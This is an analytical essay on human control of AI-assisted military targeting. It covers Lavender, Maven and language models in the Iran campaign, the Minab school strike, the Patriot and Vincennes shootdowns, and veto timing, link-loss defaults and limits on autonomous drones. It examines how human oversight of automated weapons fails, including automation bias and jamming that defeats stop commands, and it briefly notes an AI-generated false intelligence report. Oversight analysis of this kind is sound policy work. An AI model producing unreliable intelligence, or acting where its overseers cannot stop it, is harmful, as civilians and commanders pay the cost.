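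Neither experiment shows what happens when a review shrinks from ten minutes to 20 seconds. Reviewers would probably defer more, because checking a recommendation takes longer than accepting it, but no one can derive a safe minimum review time from these results. The Pentagon might have to look for one under the WARP Act, a Senate bill that would require it to determine when AI improves or degrades its operators' performance.

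### Lavender

The best-known wartime account of hurried approval concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the military relied heavily on the system's target lists. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

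The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) acknowledged that Lavender exists but rejected this description of it. According to The Cove, the IDF called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and dismissed the reported figures as "baseless in fact".

If the officers' account is accurate, reviewers had too little information as well as too little time. Most men in Gaza weren't fighters, so confirming that a target was male did almost nothing to show whether the software had correctly identified him as a fighter. Another 20 seconds on the same check wouldn't have helped.

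The IDF says analysts examined each target properly. The Cove argues that if this is accurate, the safeguards may have been adequate, but the military hasn't documented them well enough to withstand independent review. Records of how long officers spent on each name, and how many names they rejected, would settle much of the dispute.

### The tempo of the Iran campaign

How fast American forces struck targets in Iran is better documented than how they reviewed them. They hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, on 28 February, and 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In a sworn declaration quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the military used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000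 separate targets within 96 hours.

Most of this work ran through the Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes Maven combining radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action covering the direction of attack and the munitions.

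Language models worked inside or alongside this system. Lyngaas cites multiple sources who said Anthropic's Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. The Decoder repeats earlier press reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In a declaration the Pentagon submitted in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI, Stanley said a government version of the Grok chatbot contributed to Maven's workflows.

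None of these figures measures how long anyone spent checking a target. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small", but he didn't give a number. Congress may not have a figure either. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that he lacked the detail to know whether a person was always involved in approving strikes.

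The monthly total suggests that there was time for careful review. It averages about 430 targets a day, so nine reviewers sharing the work could spend ten minutes on each. Staff can also check fixed sites, such as naval bases, before a war begins.

### The Minab school

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children.

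The school building once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian naval base. Satellite images show that a wall had separated the two since 2015 and that the school soon had its own entrances, according to an analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By 2018 the images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

Officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, people briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times (2026). Officials couldn't yet explain why nobody had double-checked the data. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database.

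In July, three sources told CNN that military officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had for months put off ordering the standard intelligence review that would help explain the strike.

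The role of AI is less certain. In March, sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the strike to human error. In a Bloomberg investigation published in September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with stale intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that investigation, but its headline goes well beyond what Bloomberg reported.

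Bloomberg reported that Maven helped staff build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours, and that some Central Command personnel expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven didn't flag the school. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

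These accounts are compatible. People let the record go out of date, and other people apparently assumed that software would detect the error. No published finding establishes that an AI model selected the school or misidentified it as a military building. The Pentagon hadn't released its report as of 26 November. Bloomberg reported in October that officials planned to hold it until after the midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026).

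If the officials' description is right, the staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the target was sound. That is the same kind of mistake Skitka's students made when they missed events that their computer aid didn't mention.

The approval step at Minab had other weaknesses. Semafor notes that human reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Another ten minutes with the same file would probably have changed nothing, but using that time to get a recent photograph might have saved the school. The Intercept (2026) quotes a description of proper practice in which staff corroborate a target with other intelligence and examine it and any nearby civilians as close to real time as possible.

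According to the Bloomberg investigation, Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and no official whose job was to raise civilian harm objections reviewed the site before the strike.

The building had also been in the same place for years, so striking it was not urgent in the way that striking a mobile launcher is. Bloomberg traces the rush to an order for an extensive assault in the last days of February. American leaders set that deadline and could have left this target for the second day while somebody checked it.

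### Errors that start before the target list

AI can also mislead a commander long before anyone nominates a target. During the Iran war, the US military circulated a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and forces began planning a response. Staff had used AI to produce the report, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

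Without independent information, an officer approving action against that ship could still have made a terrible decision, even with plenty of time, full authority and a supportive commander. Independent information is therefore the most important of the four conditions. It also takes the most work to provide, because a commander can grant time or authority with an order, but someone has to collect the evidence.

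### The September hearing and faster tools

According to Oliverio, witnesses warned Congress on 16 September that human approval might not be enough because AI was taking a larger part in identifying and recommending targets while leaving people less time to intervene. Critics raised this concern about both software that advises people and weapons that choose their own targets.

The hearing was probably the one described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Feldstein was a witness, along with researchers from Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch. The commission is a bipartisan House body that can't pass laws, so its hearing matters mainly as pressure on legislative committees.

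Military software is getting faster. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a product built on AI agents and notes continuing concern about how to govern them. According to an article reposted on techyes.pages.dev, an official told Katrina Manson that Maven had already raised American capacity from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models could raise it to 5,000.

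A commander can take longer than a few seconds to approve an option that a tool produced in seconds, and could use the time saved to send a drone to look at the target. But every new option needs checking, and an agent that runs several steps of the analysis gives the approver more work to inspect.

Most of the proposals before Congress would protect the approval step without specifying what has to happen during it. Just Security found that a group of Senate bills doesn't settle how much time, information and independence an operator needs. Some do include useful details. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review, and Senator Adam Schiff's would require operators to assess whether outputs comply with the law.

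A House bill is more specific about evidence. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI for the first five years, and would exempt missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This is a good idea, but the stale record at Minab came from an ordinary intelligence database, so a commander might have satisfied the rule by consulting the same wrong entry. A requirement for recent evidence from a separate source would work better.

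### The case for keeping per-strike approval

Defenders of this design can point out that many targets aren't urgent and that commands can assign more reviewers. Minab strengthens their argument, because the missing safeguard was a fairly ordinary check that staff could have done at any time over several years.

Retired officers add that software gives the approver better information. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. A program that reads everything might find the 2019 note saying the base is now a school. After the strike, according to Bloomberg's investigation, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers missed.

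People make these mistakes without AI too. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with the 2015 American strike on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, and with a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians after the military misidentified its target. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. A fair test of AI-assisted approval would compare it with this record, not with perfect human judgment.

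So far the record doesn't show that AI has made approval safer. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. The headline describes a correlation, and many other things affect how many civilians die in a war. But the software's advocates claim a benefit, so they should be able to produce evidence of it.

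One of Shabibi's cases gives some reason to doubt that software will catch human errors. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in a helicopter attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

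By that account, the software worked as intended. It found a vehicle but couldn't determine who was inside, and a person still had to decide whether the vehicle was a threat. Better detection can therefore give a commander more hard judgments to make during a raid, when there is very little time.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors. He puts more weight on checking results afterwards than on whether a person or a machine decided. He also said militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they don't get them. Palantir evidently could build such a check into Maven but added it only after the strike, which supports his last point.

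### When approval becomes a formality

Per-strike approval works best against fixed targets, where the approver can order a new photograph and wait for it. It can also work against a mobile launcher if a drone keeps the launcher in view and the approver sees the live video, because the evidence arrives before the deadline. Approval becomes a formality when the approver sees only the software's summary, or when the pace of strikes sets the length of the review. It cannot work when an incoming missile leaves less time than a person needs to understand what is on the screen.

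Most commands will fall between these cases, and their officers may not know how well their reviews are working. A low refusal rate, such as one target in 500, could mean that the software is excellent or that approvers aren't examining the targets.

Airport X-ray software occasionally inserts a picture of a fake weapon into the image of a real bag, and supervisors record whether the screener notices. A command could test its target reviewers the same way in exercises by planting 50 bad targets in a list of 1,000, including a few former military buildings that are now schools. It could run the exercise with ten minutes per target, then two minutes, then 20 seconds. If reviewers caught 40 of the planted errors at ten minutes and four at 20 seconds, the commander would know roughly how fast that staff could work and still catch most bad targets.

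## Supervising a machine and stopping it in time

Supervision with a veto lets the machine attack unless an officer stops it. To do that, the officer has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide to stop the machine, and send the command, which the machine must then obey. The veto works only if

notice + understand + decide + send + take effect < time available

The time a supervisor has to stop a machine's error runs from the first visible sign of the error to the last moment when a stop command still works. That last moment is when a gun fires, or shortly before impact for a missile that operators can abort in flight. If the machine is wrong but the screen looks normal, the supervisor has no time to stop it, however long the engagement lasts.

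Suppose there are 30 seconds between the first sign of trouble and the last chance to stop. The times below are invented, though the 10 seconds for understanding fits the driving experiment described earlier.

| Step | Crew expecting trouble | Crew six quiet hours into a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 s | 15 s |
| Understand | 10 s | 18 s |
| Decide | 3 s | 5 s |
| Send the command | 1 s | 1 s |
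| Command takes effect | 3 s | 3 s |
| Total | 20 s | 42 s |

The first crew has 10 seconds to spare and the second is 12 seconds late, even though their equipment is identical. A late veto can still limit the damage if the machine is carrying out a series of attacks. But a machine that starts a new attack every 10 seconds would begin four more before the second crew's command took effect.

### The Tornado

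On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw the missile's symbol coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

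Almost nothing on the screen suggested a mistake. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because it lost power, without warning its crew. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of nearby aircraft.

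The inquiry also criticised the classification rules, which programmers had based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. This made the rules broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. The Army had trained its crews to fire early and trust the system. Had this crew waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The training discouraged waiting because it would have been the wrong response to a real anti-radiation missile.

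FlightGlobal adds that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks and that the battery had successfully engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before. One minute split equally among 50 tracks is 1.2 seconds each. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

The British summary doesn't specify the operating mode. It describes the crew launching the missile, so a person may have approved the attack rather than failed to stop it. The case is still relevant to a veto, because a crew that approves a wrong classification after a minute's thought would be unlikely to veto it in the same time.

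### The F/A-18

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. By then commanders had added a safeguard, which *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes. Hawley, an Army research psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's later effort to improve the vigilance of Patriot's operators.

Commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge at the battalion command post ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched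 for the missile and found the F/A-18.

Central Command's inquiry described the launch differently. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and each grew more confident because the others agreed. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley considers the order to ready the launchers "tantamount to an order to engage", so both accounts may describe the same order, though they differ on whether the officer meant to fire.

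The officer could still have stopped the missile, because Patriot operators can abort one in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not doing so. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and Central Command decided against any disciplinary action. Hawley's view is more convincing, because somebody who believes a ballistic missile is about to land on friendly troops has no reason to abort the interceptor. The agreement among the three posts would have made doubt even less likely.

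The safeguard failed because setting the same switch to "ready" let a person fire in a less automatic mode but let the machine fire in automatic mode. Under pressure, the officer either forgot which mode the batteries were in or had never known.

### Rare mistakes among thousands of aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the US defense secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

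Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, only about one for every 20,500 sorties. But those shootdowns were two of its 11 engagements, or 18%. A crew could therefore be right that the system almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile and still face a substantial chance that a target the system identified as a missile was a friendly aircraft. Crews who had trained mainly on real threats had little preparation for such misidentifications.

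The board blamed a poor fit between the system and the war. A largely automatic system whose operators trusted it would suit a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, and the airspace was full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted the encrypted identification system fixed, which had failed in many exercises.

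Immediately after the second shoot-down, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved. This replaced a veto with approval for each strike. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for that, so the change largely took Patriot out of action, though fortunately there were no more missiles for it to stop.

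The Army later added oversight to the firing process and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. British commanders ordered an identification check with controllers after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. But Hawley found that as of 2017, Patriot training still wasn't much longer and similar mistakes kept occurring in operational tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

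### The *Vincennes*

The cruiser USS *Vincennes* had more time and better data than the Patriot crews when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In a review included in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the captain's decision time at just under five minutes. During that time the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats and turning hard at 30 knots with a jammed gun.

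The ship's Aegis combat system collected accurate sensor data. The airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. The decision to fire came only 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report. An operator had also reported a military identification signal, which may have come from another aircraft near the airport, because the equipment kept receiving signals from the same area unless someone changed the setting by hand.

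The altitude mistake puzzled the chairman most. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers at least part of an explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When the captain asked about the old number, the answer, "descending", described the American jet instead of the airliner.

The crew failed to use correct data, but the system had made it easy to ask for the wrong data, so the usual summary that the machine was right and the people were wrong is a little unfair to them. The chairman recommended that the Navy examine a display showing directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He cleared the crew of culpable conduct and doubted that the altitude alone had settled the captain's decision, though he was also defending his own service after a disaster.

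Before the *Vincennes* fired, the captain of the nearby USS *Sides* concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, because it was climbing steadily and he saw no radar emissions typical of a fighter. He didn't warn the *Vincennes* because he assumed that its more advanced radar gave it better information.

### Similar machines, different habits

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) compares how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis. Both systems can identify a threat and fire by themselves while a person can still halt the engagement, and both also have modes that leave the firing to a person. The services trained people to use these options quite differently.

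| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred practice | Official guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help identify each track, even when the system could do it |
| Training | Critics found too many rote drills and too little judgement | Manuals warned that identification equipment might be faulty |
| Typical failure | The crew accepted a wrong classification | The crew misunderstood accurate data |

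CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong track. The system needed human approval, but with an undertrained crew it effectively fired by itself. This is good evidence that the mode listed in a manual is a poor guide to how much control people exercise.

The evidence doesn't show that the Navy's approach is safer, because there are only a few accidents to compare and they happened in different wars. When time was short, the Navy's rule produced the same answer as the Army's. A 1991 training manual told crews to get more aircraft to look at a contact that didn't answer the identification query, but to assume it was an enemy if there wasn't enough time.

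CSET also states that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian. The chairman's review contradicts this, stating that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft and that the sensors gave no clear sign that this one wasn't a fighter. The chairman's account is more specific, and on that account even a calmer crew would have had no "civilian" label to read on the screen.

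### A stop order that took five minutes

A more recent accident shows how long it can take to stop firing after somebody has noticed the mistake. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook American F/A-18s in the Red Sea for anti-ship missiles. It shot down one, whose two crew members ejected safely, and narrowly missed another. The captain had decided to fire, so automatic mode wasn't the cause.

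In *Five minutes of chaos*, Seck reports from the Navy's investigation that a military lawyer with the carrier's strike group first spotted that the "missile" on the display was friendly. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain took almost five minutes to give the order to hold fire. The *Gettysburg* had launched both missiles within about a minute, so only an almost instant order could have prevented the second launch.

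According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. They also didn't know that their identification system wasn't working. The ship had operated with the strike group for only seven of the previous 45 days. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives.

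Faster software might have helped identify the jets, but it wouldn't have given the lawyer a way to stop the attack. A veto needs a short, practised route from whoever notices a mistake to whoever can end the attack. A sensible rule would let several people order a pause and require one senior officer to lift it, at least when no missile is about to hit the ship.

### Watching for hours, and watching many machines

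After the 2003 shoot-downs, an Army general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley drew on decades of automation research to answer that people are poor at staying vigilant when nothing unusual happens. Once a machine does the work, they also lose track of the situation, so they notice trouble later and take longer to regain control. Over months, they lose the skills they would need to take over.

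Long success makes this worse, because a crew that has never seen the machine fail stops checking it. Skitka's students behaved in much the same way after far less practice, missing many events when their computer aid gave no alert. Hawley concludes that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He would still use such systems, but with longer training built around difficult cases, and with crews who stay in the job long enough to learn when to trust the machine.

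One person supervising a swarm of drones has the further problem of dividing attention. As a rough upper limit:

machines per supervisor = time between necessary checks ÷ time per check

If every drone needs a 10-second look once a minute, one person can supervise six. One of the Chinese procurement requests described earlier sought simultaneous control of more than 80 airborne assets. At 10 seconds each, a single supervisor would take over 13 minutes to look at 80 of them once. These figures are calculated rather than measured from real operators, and they assume that drones need attention one at a time, whereas in a coordinated attack many would need it at once.

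Designers can raise the number of drones one person can supervise by having software alert the supervisor to those that need a closer look. This works for faults the software can detect, such as a drone leaving its area, but works badly when the software has misclassified a bus as a launcher with high confidence, because it won't raise an alert. A single command that halts the whole swarm is more promising, since the supervisor then has to find only one mistake. However, one false alarm stops every drone, and a commander who has seen this happen a few times may discourage people from using the command.

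Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military fields a system. That is true of the display and the stop command, but a commander can still assign fewer drones to each supervisor, though this gives up some of the staff savings that made the swarm attractive.

### When the link fails

If an enemy jams a stop command, the attack goes ahead, and the supervisor may not know the command didn't arrive. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the machine does when it loses contact.

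| Default | Main advantage | Main danger | How an enemy could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop attacking | No unsupervised attacks | Leaves a ship or unit undefended | Jam the link to disable the whole force |
| Return to a set point | Saves the drone and may restore contact | The drone may cross friendly airspace without being able to identify itself | Jam the link to clear an area, or follow the drones home |
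| Continue | The mission survives jamming | Nobody can correct a mistake | Jam the link, then show the machine decoys |

Stopping is the best of these options for an ordinary strike near civilians. If the weapon continues, limits set in advance replace the supervisor's veto just when the enemy is interfering, so continuing is acceptable only if officials would have approved the weapon without a supervisor. Returning is a reasonable choice for a drone that hasn't begun its attack, but it is no use to a missile already on its way, which would need a way to destroy itself or steer towards empty ground.

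A machine must also detect when it has lost contact with its supervisor. One solution is to send a regular "carry on" signal and have the machine stop if the signal doesn't arrive. If it stops only after 10 seconds without a signal, it can attack unsupervised for up to 10 seconds. A one-second limit would cut that to one second but would also halt attacks whenever a hill briefly blocked the radio. The signal should also depend on the supervisor doing something, because a working radio doesn't prove that anybody is watching.

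What a drone does by default when its link fails can depend on the stage of the attack. It might finish attacking a launcher that the supervisor had already examined but not select a new target. This seems a good compromise in open country, but in a town a bus could pull up beside the launcher after the link failed, when the supervisor could no longer stop the attack.

Partial failure may be harder to handle than a complete loss of communication. The Tornado battery could still communicate with its neighbour, and the *Gettysburg*'s data link kept dropping out and reconnecting. Both crews had enough contact to keep operating but too little to see their mistake. A default that triggers only when the link is lost completely would not have helped in either case, so designers should also set a minimum quality of information below which the machine stops choosing targets.

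China's proposal at the United Nations would require that people be able to suspend an acceptable autonomous weapon at any time. A stop button can't meet that requirement under jamming. A weapon that halts when it stops receiving a regular signal comes much closer, but armed forces that expect heavy jamming have the most reason to reject it.

### Why missile defence is different

Militaries have accepted supervised automatic fire in close-in missile defence for decades because the targets are usually machines, the defended area is small, and waiting can kill the people on board. The same reasons support the American exemption from senior review. Hawley criticises Patriot but still wants a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, because operators who tried to control each shot could be overwhelmed.

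Under a veto system, the weapon fires if the supervisor does nothing, so whether to use one depends on whether wrongly firing or wrongly holding fire would be worse. Suppose there is a 95% chance that an object approaching a ship is a missile that would kill 40 sailors, and a 5% chance that it is a friendly jet with two people aboard. Holding fire would lead to 38 deaths on average, and firing would lead to 0.1. If the other possibility were an airliner carrying 290 people, firing would lead to 14.5 deaths on average. Firing would still be the better default, but a slightly less certain identification could change that. A crew near a busy airport should therefore be slower to switch to automatic than one in the middle of an ocean.

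Most offensive strikes lack these conditions. The target may be a person or an occupied vehicle, and it may look much like nearby civilians or civilian vehicles. The weapon may search a large area that nobody has cleared of civilians. The supervisor is often far away and depends on a radio link, whereas a ship's crew is beside its weapons. Most importantly, holding fire usually means missing an opportunity to attack rather than losing a ship.

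A veto also offers less in a strike than its supporters suggest. An officer with a working link and two minutes to study a truck could use that time to approve or refuse the attack. The veto saves time mainly when the officer is responsible for more attacks than anyone could examine, and many of those attacks then go ahead without a person having looked at the target.

The best offensive case for relying on a human veto is a rocket launcher about to fire on friendly troops. The target is a machine, though it probably has a crew, and delay could get people killed. Relying on a veto may be justified if the launcher is in open country, a drone is watching it, and the link is reliable. A commander would still have to keep the area small by deciding beforehand where the weapon may search.

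## Setting limits in advance and letting machines act

Limits set in advance suit forces that expect heavy jamming, because the machine needs no radio link after launch. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. That figure is for drones that navigate autonomously, not drones that choose their own targets, but jamming gives forces the same reason to want both. However, the commander has to express the limits in terms a small computer can check.

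### What a commander can limit

| Limit | What the software checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Whether the object matches a listed type with enough confidence | Decoys, captured vehicles, a crew trying to surrender |
| Area | Whether the weapon and target are inside a boundary on a map | Who else has entered the area since launch |
| Duration | A clock | Anything that changes before time runs out |
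| Number of attacks | A counter | Whether the first attack already achieved the purpose |
| Civilian harm | How many people the camera detects within a set distance | People indoors or under trees, and whether the target is worth the risk |
| Conditions for abort | A list of events, such as losing its position or seeing a bus | Any event that nobody put on the list |

A time limit is the most reliable of these because the weapon doesn't have to recognise anything to obey it. A geographic boundary is nearly as good if the weapon knows where it is, which is harder under jamming. Russia's V2U drone can compare its camera footage with stored images of the ground to estimate its position, according to Ukrainian intelligence findings reported in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). If a drone's estimate of its position could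 be 300 metres out in any direction, a commander who wants it to stay inside a 2 km square has to program a 1.4 km square, which is about half the area.

Counting attacks to enforce a limit is simple for one weapon but not for a swarm. Twenty drones that are allowed five attacks in total need to signal one another when they have attacked. If jamming prevents that, the commander has to send only five drones or accept up to twenty attacks.

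Civilian harm is the hardest limit to turn into a rule. The law of armed conflict prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A program can count people near a launcher, but the advantage of destroying the launcher depends on whether it is about to fire or has run out of rockets. A commander can avoid the comparison by setting a stricter rule, such as no attack if the camera detects anyone within 100 metres. A drone following that rule would pass up some lawful attacks, and it could still kill people the camera can't see, such as a family inside a barn.

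Short, narrow limits also make up for imperfect recognition:

expected false matches = civilian objects examined × share wrongly identified

The imaginary drone from the discussion of American policy hunts missile launchers. Suppose it examines 300 lorries in two hours and mistakes one lorry in 500 for a launcher. It would make 0.6 false matches on average, and if it met no real launcher first, the chance that it would attack a lorry would be about 45%. If a smaller area and a shorter search cut the number of lorries to 30, the chance would fall to about 6% with the same software. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but in fog the drone might mistake most of the lorries for launchers.

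### Ten tanks, twenty minutes later

In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks split up to find cover before the swarm arrives, so the decision to attack the formation is already out of date.

Suppose there were ten tanks and each can cross the local country at 30 km/h. The area in which any one of them could be, a given time after the sighting, is:

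area = π × (speed × time)²

When the brigade launches the swarm, 20 minutes after the sighting, a tank could be 10 km away, anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres. If the brigade had launched after five minutes, the tank could have travelled at most 2.5 km, and the area would have been about 20 square kilometres, a sixteenth of the size. Rivers and woods would make both areas smaller, but they grow with every minute the swarm spends flying and searching.

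What the brigade commander approved was an attack on those ten tanks in an open field. That decision covers some of what the swarm might find much better than the rest:

| What the swarm finds | Does the original decision cover it? |
|---|---|
| Six tanks still in the field | Yes |
| Two tanks on a nearby road, which a scout drone has followed throughout | Yes, if the road is as clear of civilians as the field was |
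| One tank of the same model 8 km away, which nobody has tracked | Doubtful, because it may belong to another unit |
| One of the ten, now parked against an occupied farmhouse | It covers the tank, but not the risk to the people inside |
| One of the ten, with its crew standing outside and their hands up | No, because the law protects people who surrender |
| A friendly tank of the same model | No |

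The last case is realistic in Ukraine, where both sides use Soviet-designed tanks.

With a boundary 1 km from the original position and a five-minute search, the swarm would attack only tanks that had hardly moved, and nearly any enemy tank it found would be one of the ten. With a 10 km boundary and an hour to search, it would in effect be hunting for any tank of that model. Just Security suggests that sending the drones after individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment even within a fixed area. That argument is convincing for the wide search but seems too strict for the narrow one, where the boundary is good evidence that a tank is one of the ten.

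The wide search may be lawful. A commander could look at the whole 314 square kilometres, find out who lives there and where friendly units are, and approve a hunt for any enemy tank. But that would be a different decision, and under Directive 3000.09 the weapon would probably count as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous and so need senior review. The danger is that a brigade approves the narrower attack but carries out the wide search.

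Software could guard against this by checking the assumption behind the approval. The swarm might attack only if it found at least six tanks within 1 km of the reported position, and otherwise turn back. But an enemy who learns the rule will scatter at the first sound of a drone. A brigade unwilling to accept that risk could instead send a scout drone to keep watching the tanks.

### Is a machine like a subordinate officer?

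Setting limits for a machine closely resembles mission command, but a human subordinate understands the purpose, can refuse, and can be punished.

A lieutenant ordered to destroy tanks so that they can't reach a bridge will see that the attack is no longer needed if the bridge collapses, but the swarm would keep hunting the tanks. This difference is narrowing because large AI models can now work from a stated purpose and notice when a plan no longer serves it. A cheap drone with a small image-recognition program can't do this, and a larger model may interpret its orders in a way the commander never intended.

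Engineers can program a drone to abort when it detects a bus, and a large model may refuse an order it was trained to reject, but a lieutenant can also refuse for a reason nobody anticipated.

Punishment is the clearest difference. A drone has no career or liberty to lose, so the threat of a court martial can't make it careful. One advantage of software is that engineers can correct every copy after a mistake, whereas disciplining one lieutenant may teach the others very little. But a hundred lieutenants are unlikely to misread the same lorry in the same way, while every copy of the software will make the same mistake until somebody finds it.

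The Cove bases the commander's accountability on Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which deal with a superior's duty to prevent and respond to violations by subordinates. Those rules fit a drone badly because they depend on a subordinate who can commit a violation. If nobody intended to hit a civilian lorry and nobody knew the software was likely to, it may be hard to convict anyone.

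The usual reply is that responsibility stays with whoever set the limits. On this view, a commander who launches a drone has carried out an attack, not delegated one to a subordinate, just as an artillery officer has when a shell lands somewhere the officer can't see. This is largely right, and it makes Just Security's doubt about who would answer for the scattered tanks easier to resolve. Tanks can be expected to move, so a commander who gives them 20 minutes' start and sets a 10 km boundary has chosen to have the drone search for them and should answer for that choice.

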